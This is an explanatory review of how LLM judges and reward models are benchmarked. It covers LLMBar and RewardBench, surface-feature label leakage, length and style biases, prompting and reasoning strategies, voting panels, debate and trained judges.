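All four results were better than those with shuffled labels. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers instead of comparisons, and its kappa was only 0.068. Chen and colleagues also ran the same predictors on a collection built by an overlapping team, in which the label records which version of a text the generating process was told to produce. The predictors got 99.6% of those labels right from surface features.

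The paper gives no human ceiling for the public sets, so their validation power is unknown. On MT-Bench, people agree with each other 81% of the time when ties are excluded, which would put its validation power at roughly 14 points.

Better answers are often fuller and better organised, so a surface rule can agree with a careful voter. Sequences of three to five characters can also contain whole words, so they capture some content. The 67.4% therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of MT-Bench's votes were shallow. But a judge that scores 75% on these votes is only 7.6 points above that figure, so it has gained much less by reading the answers than its 25-point lead over chance suggests.

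The audit also helps to explain why *Reliability without Validity* could find almost no link between length and judges' verdicts on MT-Bench. The leak is in the labels, so the votes used to test a judge can be easy to predict from surface features even if the judge has no length bias.

On MT-Bench, predictors score 0.300 from single answers and 0.348 from pairs when both results are put on the same scale. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, they score lower from pairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing single answers makes the sets look much safer than they are, but their MT-Bench comparison is misleading because it sets a kappa of 0.30 for single answers against an accuracy of 67.4% for pairs. It is still sensible to test a predictor in the format the judge will use, but these results don't show that the other format badly understates the problem.

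Chen and colleagues also trained predictors on one set and tested them on another, which was possible for only two of the twenty combinations because the others use different kinds of label. The kappas were 0.157 and 0.109, well below those for predictors trained and tested on the same set, so most of what the predictors learned was specific to one benchmark. This suggests that a judge with the same preference for longer or shorter answers on every benchmark would gain less than the table indicates, unless someone had tuned it on the benchmark being used.

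### How a length control reversed the bias

RewardBench shows how trying to remove one shortcut can create another. Reward models were known to favour long answers, so Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that right answers would be about as long as the wrong ones or shorter. Chen and colleagues found that the right answer is longer in 40.3% of the pairs. Always picking the shorter answer is therefore right for 59.7% of them, apparently with pairs of equal length counted as correct.

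The safety section may be part of the reason. In 490 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the right response is to refuse a request, and a refusal is often shorter than an answer that complies. This is a guess, since the 59.7% covers the whole benchmark and the figure could differ greatly between sections.

The tilt towards longer wrong answers is harmless if every judge under test favours long answers, because it only makes their task harder. It becomes a problem when some judges favour short answers. It is most likely to mislead when comparing an ordinary judge with one trained to resist length, because if the second scores higher, it may have learned to read more carefully or merely to prefer short answers.

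Chen and colleagues did not audit LLMBar separately. Its pairs make up only 14% of RewardBench, so one can infer little about them from the overall result. LLMBar could well have a stronger tilt than RewardBench, because Zeng and colleagues sought wrong answers with more surface appeal.

### Crossing content with style

A benchmark does not reward a preference for plain or elaborate style if it contains every combination of right and wrong content with the two styles. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models this way. It has a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt.

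One example asks about Schrödinger's cat. The right answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave them almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues divide the nine pairs into three groups by which answer, if either, has the more elaborate style. The table shows what two rules that ignore content would score if they guessed whenever both answers had the same style. It also shows the results of two models from 2024.

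| Pairs | Prefers elaborate style | Prefers plain style | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer more elaborate | 100% | 0% | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| Same style | 50% | 50% | 74.7% | 67.6% |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | 0% | 100% | 46.6% | 69.4% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 70.1% | 64.8% |

Both rules average 50%, but the individual rows show which style a model favours. Skywork loses more than 42 points when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. SOLAR scores 12 points higher on those pairs than on pairs where the right answer is the more elaborate one, so it seems to favour plain answers.

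SOLAR's leaning would look like skill on LLMBar. Lambert and colleagues report that it scored 80.6% on the Neighbor pairs and 75.0% on the natural pairs. GPT-4, with the plain prompt in 2023, scored 64.2% on the Neighbor pairs and 93.5% on the natural pairs. Most judges do worse on Neighbor than on the natural pairs, so the reverse pattern is a reason for suspicion.

Crossing doesn't remove every surface difference. In RM-Bench's chat section, the detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) when right and 406 when wrong. With Markdown, the averages are 423 and 489. A judge could therefore still benefit from preferring the shorter answer when both answers have the same style. Chen and colleagues report 3,981 pairs, which equals three for each of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts rather than all nine, so their 54.7% may not measure the effect of the full crossing.

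The same idea could be applied to LLMBar by rewriting its answers. In the Catalonia pair, the right answer could become a well-organised paragraph about the referendum, and the wrong one could become just "Catalonia is in the northeast of Spain." A judge that prefers short answers would then get the new pair wrong. Someone would need to check by hand that the rewriting hadn't changed which answer is right.

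Another method keeps the answers and changes the instruction. If the question in the cube pair becomes how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general, the explanation with the formula is right and "96" is wrong. Any rule that looks only at the answers picks the same one both times, so it scores exactly 50% across the two versions. Many Neighbor and GPTInst pairs could be doubled this way, because each wrong answer began as a reply to a different instruction. Somebody would still have to check that the original right answer is worse for the new instruction.

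LLMBar's small Normal and Negation sets already work like this. In Negation, the user asks for an unhelpful answer. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4, with a few rules in its prompt, scored 100% on Normal and 97.5% on Negation. PaLM 2 scored 98.3% and 80.5%. LLaMA-2-70B scored 99.2% and 5.9%, so it must have kept the same verdict more than 93% of the time after the request was reversed. Its near-perfect score on Normal evidently depended little on the request.

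### Testing a judge in both directions

Chen and colleagues turn this into a general requirement. A sound judge should keep its verdict when only the surface of a text changes, and alter its verdict when the substance changes. They measure the two properties separately:

S = share of surface edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of substantive edits after which the verdict changes

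Most research on judges' biases measures something like S. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Neither number means much alone, and averaging them gives both of these useless judges the same score of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on overclaiming in scientific sentences, not on instruction following. Some of their substantive edits broadened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The surface edits changed the formatting, formality or order of clauses.

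One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three people, who did not know which sentence was the original, decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. If a language model had decided which edits changed the substance, the test would have measured agreement between models. Of 478 edited pairs, 342 were kept, 246 with substantive edits and 96 with surface edits.

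The judges graded the sentences on a scale, and Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of surface edits. This prevents a judge from looking sensitive just because it changes its verdict often. At these cut-offs, the seven judges ignored almost all the changes that didn't matter (mean S of 0.945) but missed about two-thirds of those that did (mean R of 0.319).

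The judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, with an S of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had an S of 0.979 but an R of only 0.093, so a study that measured only surface bias would have ranked it above Claude. Every judge was better at noticing a wider claim than a more forceful one, with means of 0.383 and 0.262. They did worst when an edit removed a hedge, which changed their verdicts only 21% of the time.

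These numbers should be read with caution. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. Grading was also unstable in some cases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded an item, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. A judge that reliably misses a deleted "may" might still detect that an answer doesn't address the question, which is usually a much larger error.

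The S of 0.945 also doesn't measure the effect of length. Chen and colleagues had planned two kinds of surface edit that made sentences longer, but their annotators disagreed too often about whether these edits changed the claim. Some of the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after the team filtered these out, one annotator held that describing a thing more precisely changes the claim. Anyone who pads LLMBar answers to test for length bias will face the same difficulty, because it is hard to add words without adding or changing content.

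### When the judge's own model wrote the wrong answer

A different kind of shortcut can arise from who wrote the answers. A GPT-4 judge may have an advantage on GPTOut, where GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers, or a disadvantage if it favours text like its own. The two effects could cancel out, so an unremarkable score doesn't rule out either.

Comparisons with judges whose base models wrote none of these answers are inconclusive. PaLM 2 scored 62.8% on GPTOut and 66.8% on GPTInst with the plain prompt. Relative to PaLM 2, GPT-4 did four points better on its own wrong answers than on ChatGPT's, which could easily be chance, but relative to LLaMA-2-70B it did almost 30 points worse. The two subsets differ in more than who wrote them, so the result depends heavily on which judge GPT-4 is compared with.

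A proper test would have two models write wrong answers to the same instructions, then use both models to judge the whole collection. If each model judges pairs containing its own wrong answers more accurately than the other model's results would predict, models have an advantage in judging their own answers. If each is less accurate than predicted, the models favour their own style.

Benchmark builders can also avoid much of the problem. In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a judge's preference for GPT-4o's style favours neither. In the part of the safety section where the wrong answer is a harmful reply, a different model wrote that reply. Chen and colleagues did not use the models that wrote and checked their edits as judges.

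### Pairs in the training data

LLMBar's pairs and labels have been public since 2023, and RewardBench has also distributed them since 2024. A model trained on them could give the right verdict from memory. Lambert and colleagues raise this risk for the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench material in RewardBench, and it applies equally to LLMBar. Memorization could therefore explain part of a recent model's high score, though the score alone isn't enough to tell how much.

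Exposure during training could also lower a model's score. The wrong answers in Neighbor come from collections that developers use as training data, where they serve as good replies to similar instructions. A model trained on such a collection has learned to produce these replies, so even if it has never seen the benchmark's labels, it may rate one too highly when it is paired with a different instruction.

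One warning sign of contamination is a judge that agrees with labels known to be mistaken, as Land and Bikel found with a Skywork reward model. A more direct test is to change the instruction so that the other answer becomes right, and see whether the judge switches. A judge that has memorized the published verdict may repeat it. Failure to switch doesn't prove contamination, since it could also come from a preference for surface features. But a judge that switches correctly on most pairs is unlikely to be relying on memorized verdicts or surface features.

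The most convincing check is to build new pairs by the same methods and keep them private. If a judge scores 90% on LLMBar and 75% on the new pairs, LLMBar may have been in its training data, or the new pairs may be harder. Testing a model released before LLMBar, such as LLaMA-2-70B, can help separate these explanations. If the older model scores about the same on both sets, the new pairs are probably no harder, and the first judge's lower score on them is good evidence that training on LLMBar inflated its LLMBar score.

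## Improving a judge: prompts, reasoning and panels

A developer whose judge prefers attractive wrong answers can change its prompt, have it reason before it decides, combine several verdicts, or train a new judge. Zeng and colleagues used LLMBar to compare prompts in 2023, and later studies repeated the comparison with many more models. Some of the original gains held up, but others depended on the base model.

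### What each prompt makes the judge do

Under the plain prompt, the judge only has to pick the better answer. A strategy called Rules adds three requirements. The judge must first consider whether an answer follows the instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. It must mark an answer down if it contains more or less than the instruction requires. It must also be objective, for example by ignoring the order of the answers.

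Metrics adds a step before the comparison, in which the model receives only the instruction and writes up to three questions for checking an answer, with the most important first. For a request for three tips on staying healthy, GPT-4's questions were whether there were exactly three tips, whether they were relevant and beneficial, and whether the answer avoided any further advice. The judge then receives these questions together with the two answers. Because the model writes the questions before receiving either answer, an answer's polish can't influence them.

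With Reference, the model first answers the instruction itself, and the judge sees this answer alongside the other two. On the Catalonia question, the model would presumably mention the referendum, which would make it easier to notice that the longer answer leaves it out.

Chain-of-thought prompting requires the judge to explain its reasoning briefly before giving a verdict. A language model generates text in order, so reasons that come after the verdict can't change it.

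Swap first asks the model for two chain-of-thought verdicts, one for each order of the answers. If the verdicts agree, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the model receives both explanations, presented as a debate between two assistants, and makes the final decision. In ChatEval, which other researchers developed, several copies of the model take different roles, discuss the answers in turn, and then each give a preference.

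The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in 2023. Every strategy except the plain prompt includes Rules, and the last column is the simple mean of the four adversarial subsets.

| Strategy | Natural | Neighbor | GPTOut | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 73.1% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 78.7% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Rules, chain of thought | 94.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 76.6% |
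| Rules, Swap | 94.5% | 77.6% | 73.4% | 80.1% |
| Rules, ChatEval | 91.5% | 82.5% | 68.1% | 78.9% |
| Rules, Metrics | 93.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% | 82.0% |
| Rules, Reference | 95.5% | 80.6% | 77.7% | 82.6% |
| Rules, Metrics, Reference | 96.0% | 85.4% | 72.3% | 82.8% |

Most of the improvement came from Rules, which adds only a few lines to the prompt. The full combination added two points and takes three calls to the model instead of one. If every adversarial pair counts equally, the plain prompt scores 71.2%, Rules 81.0% and the full combination 84.5%. The combination helped most on Neighbor. It did slightly worse than the plain prompt on GPTOut, by two pairs out of 47.

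Swap starts from chain-of-thought verdicts, so comparing it with those is fairer than comparing it with Rules alone, next to which it looks unhelpful. GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers in 12.4% of adversarial pairs with chain of thought, but in only 4.0% with Swap. Calculated from the formulas for accuracy and agreement, the share of pairs that GPT-4 got right in both orders rose from 70.4% to 78.1%, while the share it got wrong in both rose only from 17.2% to 17.9%. So when GPT-4 reviewed its own conflicting explanations, it usually settled on the right answer.

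Worked examples made no clear difference. Zeng and colleagues added one or two solved pairs to the Rules prompt. One pair contrasted a brief, accurate description of an ophthalmologist's job with a flippant one about poking at people's eyes. GPT-4 scored 80.8% without examples, 79.7% with one and 79.5% with two.

Weaker models gained less from Rules, and ChatGPT gained nothing. Its adversarial score fell from 32.0% to 30.6% with Rules and reached 38.9% with the full combination. LLaMA-2-70B rose from 32.6% to 37.1% with Rules and to 43.4% with the full combination, and PaLM 2 rose from 60.7% to 65.2% and then 69.5%. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B stayed below 50%, so better prompts alone did not make them usable on these pairs.

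### When a reference helps

On the extra sets, combining Metrics and Reference raised GPT-4's accuracy on base 9 addition from 21.3% with Rules alone to 93.5%. On word constraints, such as using exactly 23 words, accuracy rose only from 46.6% to 55.6%, or by eight pairs out of 89.

A reference answer helps a judge check an addition problem, which has one correct result, but it helps little with a request for exactly 23 words. Many different responses would satisfy that request, and the judge still has to count the words in both answers. A short program can count them perfectly, so it is a better choice than a language model for rules of this kind.

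PaLM 2's results also suggest that a reference is most useful when the model can do the task. With the combination, PaLM 2's score rose from 46.3% to 92.6% on base-10 addition, which it could probably do, but fell from 55.6% to 52.8% on base-9 addition.

GPT-4's 93.5% is harder to explain in this way. The researchers had chosen base-9 problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so many of its references may have been wrong too. Even a wrong result could have helped if the working showed that the sum was in base 9. The Metrics questions may also have produced most of the gain by focusing the evaluation on the base. Zeng and colleagues did not test Metrics and Reference separately on these sets, so the gain can't be credited to the reference alone.

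A stronger model can also write the reference. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to rate answers, scored 47.7% on the adversarial pairs by itself and 59.7% with references from GPT-4. But this doesn't seem to be a general remedy for weak judges. In the ReIFE comparison, Liu and colleagues tested 25 open models, which averaged 58.0% on the adversarial pairs with references from GPT-4o and 57.5% with their own references. Many of these models evidently had trouble using a good reference as well as writing one.

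### Better judgment or a better fit to LLMBar

The rule against giving more than the instruction asked for also appears in the prompt that produces the Metrics questions, which probably explains why GPT-4 asked whether the health tips came with any further advice. The prompt for the reference asks for a concise answer. All three strategies therefore push the judge towards plainer answers, which could raise its LLMBar score even if it doesn't read the answers more closely.

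The two addition sets show that this can't be the whole explanation, because working that is correct in one is wrong in the other. With the full combination, GPT-4 scored 93.5% on base 9 and 94.4% on base 10, so it must have taken into account the base given in the instruction.

In a broader check, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o with a prompt based on the one in the LLMBar paper and with the prompts of three public leaderboards for chat models.

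| Prompt | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar style | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 78.8% | 83.2% | 75.4% |
| WildBench | 75.5% | 84.0% | 73.7% |
| AlpacaEval | 70.2% | 83.7% | 76.5% |

The LLMBar-style prompt probably improves judgment of instruction following, though some of its advantage on LLMBar may come from the push towards plainness. It was the best of the four prompts on both LLMBar and InstruSum, where people compared summaries written to a specific request. Nobody built the InstruSum pairs to make the wrong answer attractive, and Liu and colleagues kept only the 411 on which all annotators agreed. The prompt was the worst of the four on MT-Bench, as one would expect if it were tuned to LLMBar's idea of a good answer, but the loss is about eight pairs out of 200, with noisier labels, so it could be chance.

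Zeng and colleagues tested the three rules only together. A direct test of the rule against saying more than was asked would remove only that rule, then score the judge on pairs in which the fuller answer is the right one. The rule could do harm outside LLMBar. If someone asks how to clean an oven and both answers are correct but only one includes a safety warning, a judge that follows the rule strictly would prefer the one without it.

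### Reasoning before the verdict

In 2023, chain of thought lowered GPT-4's adversarial score from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues read the explanations and found that these often favoured the answer with the better surface quality even more. PaLM 2's score fell by ten points, and its positional agreement dropped from 72.1% to 39.6%.

LLaMA-2-70B's score rose from 37.1% to 39.0%, but only because its errors became less consistent. The share of pairs it got right in both orders fell from 23% to 14%.

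Reasoning can mislead a judge, as it did on the Negation set, where the user asks for an unhelpful answer. With chain of thought, PaLM 2's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 51.7%, and the March version of ChatGPT's fell from 84.7% to 29.7%. Their explanations often ignored the request for unhelpfulness and made a sound case for the helpful answer, which led them to the wrong verdict.

Soumik found nearly the opposite with newer models, comparing nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The test data were 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and 375 built to isolate single biases. With the baseline prompt, the judge had to give a verdict with reasons. With the rubric prompt, it also had to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. With chain of thought, it had to analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict. Position swapping meant judging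 each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differed. The combined method did the same with a prompt that merged the rubric and chain of thought. The table gives the results on LLMBar.

| Judge | Baseline | Rubric | Chain of thought | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
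| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |

Chain of thought was the best strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama, and it did not lower any judge's score. Only Claude's gain was statistically significant, and some of that gain may come from fewer ties. The baseline prompt already included a request for brief reasons, so this test compared brief reasoning with fuller reasoning. Zeng and colleagues had compared a brief explanation with none.

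Soumik writes that swapping lowered scores by 4 to 13 points, but the scores show drops of 1.5 to 11.1. The 13-point drop was for Llama with the combined method. Swapping lowered scores because every tie counted as an error. A single run would be right on about half of the pairs where the two orders conflict, so the drops suggest that GPT-4o contradicted itself on roughly 22% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3%. A developer who needs a winner could ask the judge to resolve these conflicts, as in the 2023 version of Swap, instead of recording a tie.

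Reasoning most likely stopped hurting because base models improved, but the prompts differ too much between the two studies to be sure. Results from 2024 fall in between. Across the 25 open models that Liu and colleagues tested, chain of thought left the average adversarial score almost unchanged, at 53.6% against 53.5%. In their comparison of base models, o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored highest at 88.6%. GPT-4o was next among OpenAI's models at 84.5%.

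Reasoning doesn't remove every surface bias. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, and subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for Markdown. Chain of thought reduced this preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on a similar scale for length, where one answer was a padded version of the other, chain of thought moved GPT-4o from −0.04, which is nearly neutral, to 0.26, a clear preference for the longer answer. GPT-4o may have given credit for the padding in its explanations, much as GPT-4 did in 2023.

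More reasoning may also be unnecessary when the correct answer is already available. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent reasoning models 600 difficult questions, each with a candidate answer and the verified solution. The models judged whether each candidate was correct and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Reducing their reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Detailed prompts cut leniency by 28.9 points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1. Comparing an answer with a known solution is much easier than choosing between two LLMBar answers, so the result is weak evidence that low effort is safe on adversarial pairs.

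### Whether a gain carries over to other models

Zeng and colleagues used five base models, too few to tell whether a procedure works in general. Liu and colleagues therefore paired each of 25 open models with each of 15 procedures, for 375 judges, and tested them on four collections, namely the two parts of LLMBar, plus MT-Bench and InstruSum.

The ranking of base models hardly depended on the procedure. The models' scores with the basic prompt correlated at 0.98 with their average scores over all 15 procedures. A team choosing a base model can therefore compare candidates with one simple prompt.

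A procedure can do well on the adversarial pairs without being among the best overall. PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them, had the highest average on the adversarial pairs, at 61.8% against 53.5% for the basic prompt. But it came seventh when Liu and colleagues paired each procedure with the model that suited it best and averaged over the four collections. Metrics with Reference, which averaged 58.3% on the adversarial pairs, was the best procedure for strong models. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest adversarial score, 87.8%, using a reference by GPT-4o, compared with 83.1% using the basic prompt.

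Weaker models tended to gain more from a suitable procedure. On the adversarial pairs, Llama 3.1 8B improved by up to 18.5 points and Llama 3.1 405B by up to 4.7. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from 14 alternative procedures tested on the same pairs, and the highest of many noisy scores has usually been raised by chance.

Elaborate procedures can also make a judge less accurate. One procedure had the judge compare the answers on several aspects of quality, each in a separate call, before reaching a verdict. It had the highest average of all 15 on LLMBar's natural pairs (77.1%) and on MT-Bench (72.5%), so a developer who tested only on ordinary pairs would have thought it the best choice. On the adversarial pairs it scored only 42.3%, 11 points below the basic prompt, probably because a wrong answer can win on clarity, depth and detail, which together outweigh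 whether it follows the instruction.

### Why extra votes add so little

If a judge is right on 70% of pairs and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes would be right on 84%. Asking the same model five times falls well short of 84%, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time.

Yang and colleagues measured how far the votes of a panel go wrong together with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes on a pair are always all right or all wrong. Their model gives each pair its own probability q that a vote will be correct, drawn from a beta distribution:

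q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's accuracy with a single vote. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and nearly every q is close to 0 or 1. Further votes on a pair then just repeat the first one. For a judge with 70% accuracy, the formula gives the following results for a majority of five:

| Correlation of errors | Accuracy of five votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% |
| 0.70 | 70.6% |
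| 0.95 | 70.0% |

On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The rise from one vote to five amounts to about eight pairs and could be noise. Independent votes would have lowered this judge's score to about 43%, because it was wrong more often than right and a majority vote amplifies the more common answer. The formula that accounts for correlation predicted the accuracy of panels on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points when votes were assumed to be independent.

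Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. The models saw the same prompt and probably share some weaknesses, which adversarial pairs tend to exploit. Before paying for a panel, a team can estimate the error correlation ρ from a few hundred labelled pairs.

### Why the gains from debate are uncertain

Yang and colleagues also had two judges debate each LLMBar pair for up to three rounds of rebuttals. Accuracy rose by 31.7 points from the first round to the last when Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, and by 24.3 points when Qwen3-4B debated it. Debates between judges from the same family, or between two of the best judges, gained only 0.5 to 5.0 points.

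The large gains may not come from the exchange of arguments. The software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, so the recorded accuracy could rise simply because a weak judge's second reply was readable and replaced that automatic vote. Yang and colleagues did not save the raw replies or record which verdicts were readable, so they can't tell how much of the gain arose this way. They present the results as a reason to keep better logs.

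Even if the gains are real, they have little practical value. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The weak judge may just have adopted the strong one's answers, in which case a developer could get the same result at lower cost by using only the strong judge. Discussion between copies of one model has not done well either. With GPT-4, ChatEval scored slightly below Rules alone. In the study by Liu and colleagues, judges that debated in different roles scored 53.9% on the adversarial pairs after one round and 53.4% after two, about the same as the basic prompt.

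### Finding the verdicts that need checking

A panel can still be useful if it shows which verdicts a person should review. When judges share errors, the number who agree is a poor guide to which verdicts need review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* introduces SCUR, a risk score that needs no gold labels. It uses three warning signs: the panel as a whole leans only weakly towards either answer; individual judges are unsure or disagree with what the rest of the panel would predict; and verdicts shift when the answers swap places or the criteria are reworded.

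The method converts each sign to a percentile z between 0 and 1, by comparison with other unlabelled pairs, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

In one LLMBar pair, three of the five judges chose the wrong answer. The three signs had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.79. None of them was extreme, but together they were enough to justify recommending a review.

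On LLMBar, the majority verdict of the five judges was wrong on 37.1% of the test pairs. Among the half with the lowest risk, 23.8% were wrong, which is a useful reduction but still leaves many errors if a team accepts those verdicts without review. The judges' own confidence did not help separate right verdicts from wrong ones, scoring 0.498 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing. SCUR scored 0.654 on the same measure, and an older statistical method for combining the votes of unreliable annotators scored 0.640. Each trial had only 83 test pairs, so the difference between these two methods could easily be chance.

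If a team has labelled pairs, it can turn a panel's votes into probabilities. Li used half of LLMBar to estimate the accuracy of 53 judges, weighted their votes accordingly, and adjusted the resulting probabilities to match how often the panel was right. On the other half, Li measured log loss, which is low when the method gives the correct answer a high probability and rises steeply for confident mistakes. All 53 judges together had a loss of 0.012, compared with 0.014 for the five most accurate. Weak judges helped because their votes helped show which pairs were hard, and because the weights could reverse the votes of a judge that was usually wrong. Without the final adjustment, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy, so keeping them makes sense mainly when a team needs reliable probabilities.

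A loss of 0.012 is surprisingly low. It corresponds to giving the gold label a typical probability of 98.8%, although roughly 5% of LLMBar's labels may be wrong or arbitrary. Good judgment alone shouldn't predict mistaken labels that well. One possible explanation is that the weights, which Li fitted to labels from the same benchmark, reflect patterns in how LLMBar was built as well as the judges' reliability. The weights might do worse on a team's own answers, so fitting them to a sample of those answers would be safer.

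### Judges trained to resist surface quality

Training can improve a small judge far more than prompting does. OffsetBias trained Llama 3 8B as a judge on data designed to counteract known biases. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting judge scored 79.9% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, compared with 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. That came close to GPT-4's 2023 results with the Rules prompt.

The judge's other results suggest that it learned more than a preference for plain answers, which would also raise its adversarial score. It scored 88.0% on the natural pairs, compared with 70.5% for Llama 3 8B, 80.0% on MT-Bench, compared with 72.5%, and 74.8% on InstruSum, compared with 61.7%. A simple preference for plainness would probably have lowered its MT-Bench score, because people there tended to favour fuller answers.

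Training on ordinary judging data can make a judge worse on adversarial pairs. Prometheus 2, a judge built on the open model Mixtral 8x7B, scored a few points higher than Mixtral on the natural pairs and MT-Bench, but it scored only 37.3% on the adversarial pairs, compared with Mixtral's 58.9%. Its training may have taught it to rely more on surface quality. A developer who tested it only on the natural pairs and MT-Bench would have missed this drop.

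Both of these judges date from 2024. In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested two trained versions of Qwen3-14B and found a 15-point gap between them, which also suggests that the choice of training data matters.

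## Choosing a benchmark for the job

Many judges do work that LLMBar doesn't test, such as marking answers against a list of requirements, ranking a batch of answers during training, or grading answers in Hindi. Newer benchmarks cover these jobs, and some judges with similar LLMBar scores perform very differently on them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) points out that tests for reward models vary in the subjects they cover and in how they measure performance.

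The right measure also depends on the job. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post by LMArena (the organisation behind Chatbot Arena), suggests using accuracy for judges that rank individual answers, as in training. For judges that rank models, it suggests rank correlation, since random errors in single verdicts tend to cancel out.

### Picking the better of two answers

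Many reward models have already been tested on LLMBar as part of *RewardBench*. Its Chat Hard section consists of all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 MT-Bench pairs in which one answer was rated 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. Every pair counts equally, so LLMBar's adversarial pairs make up 70% of the section's score and its natural pairs 22%.

The overall RewardBench score averages the sections, and Chat Hard has the same weight as the much larger Safety and Reasoning sections. A fifth section, made up of older preference data, has half that weight. LLMBar pairs therefore determine about 20% of the overall score:

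(1 / 4.5) × (419 / 456) = 0.204

A model can get a high overall score despite doing poorly on the Chat Hard pairs. In 2024, the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 99.4% on the easier chat pairs, 65.1% on Chat Hard and 83.6% overall, which put it third among the open models. For a developer who cares about instruction following, the Chat Hard score is more useful than the overall score, and scores on the separate LLMBar subsets are better still. High scores on both LLMBar and Chat Hard don't count as separate evidence, because their pairs are nearly the same.

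*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a better fit than LLMBar for testing a judge that has to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues argue that a judge should consider three things in order: whether an answer follows the instruction, whether it is correct, and whether people would like its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than the true statement "1+1=2", because it attempts the question. LLMBar concentrates on whether an answer follows the instruction, and JudgeBench on whether it is correct.

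Tan and colleagues built the pairs by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble recognising the right answer. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, a judge gets little help from differences in style. The set may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself, since it includes only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently.

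JudgeBench uses the strict scoring rule, which counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guesses would score 25% instead of 50%. Judges also fail the two benchmarks for different reasons. A judge that reads instructions carefully can still do badly on JudgeBench because the mathematics is too hard for it, while a judge that solves hard problems can overlook a request for exactly three tips.

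### Checking each requirement

Pairwise tests are only weak evidence that a judge can check every requirement on a list, as it must in rubric-based training. A judge can pick the better of two answers by detecting one important difference, even if it misses every other fault in both.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) contains 3,486 test items. Each has an instruction, one model's answer and one requirement, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the requirement. The instructions include ordinary requests with several requirements, requests with conditions or sequences of steps, longer conversations, and conversations governed by a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user writes anything.

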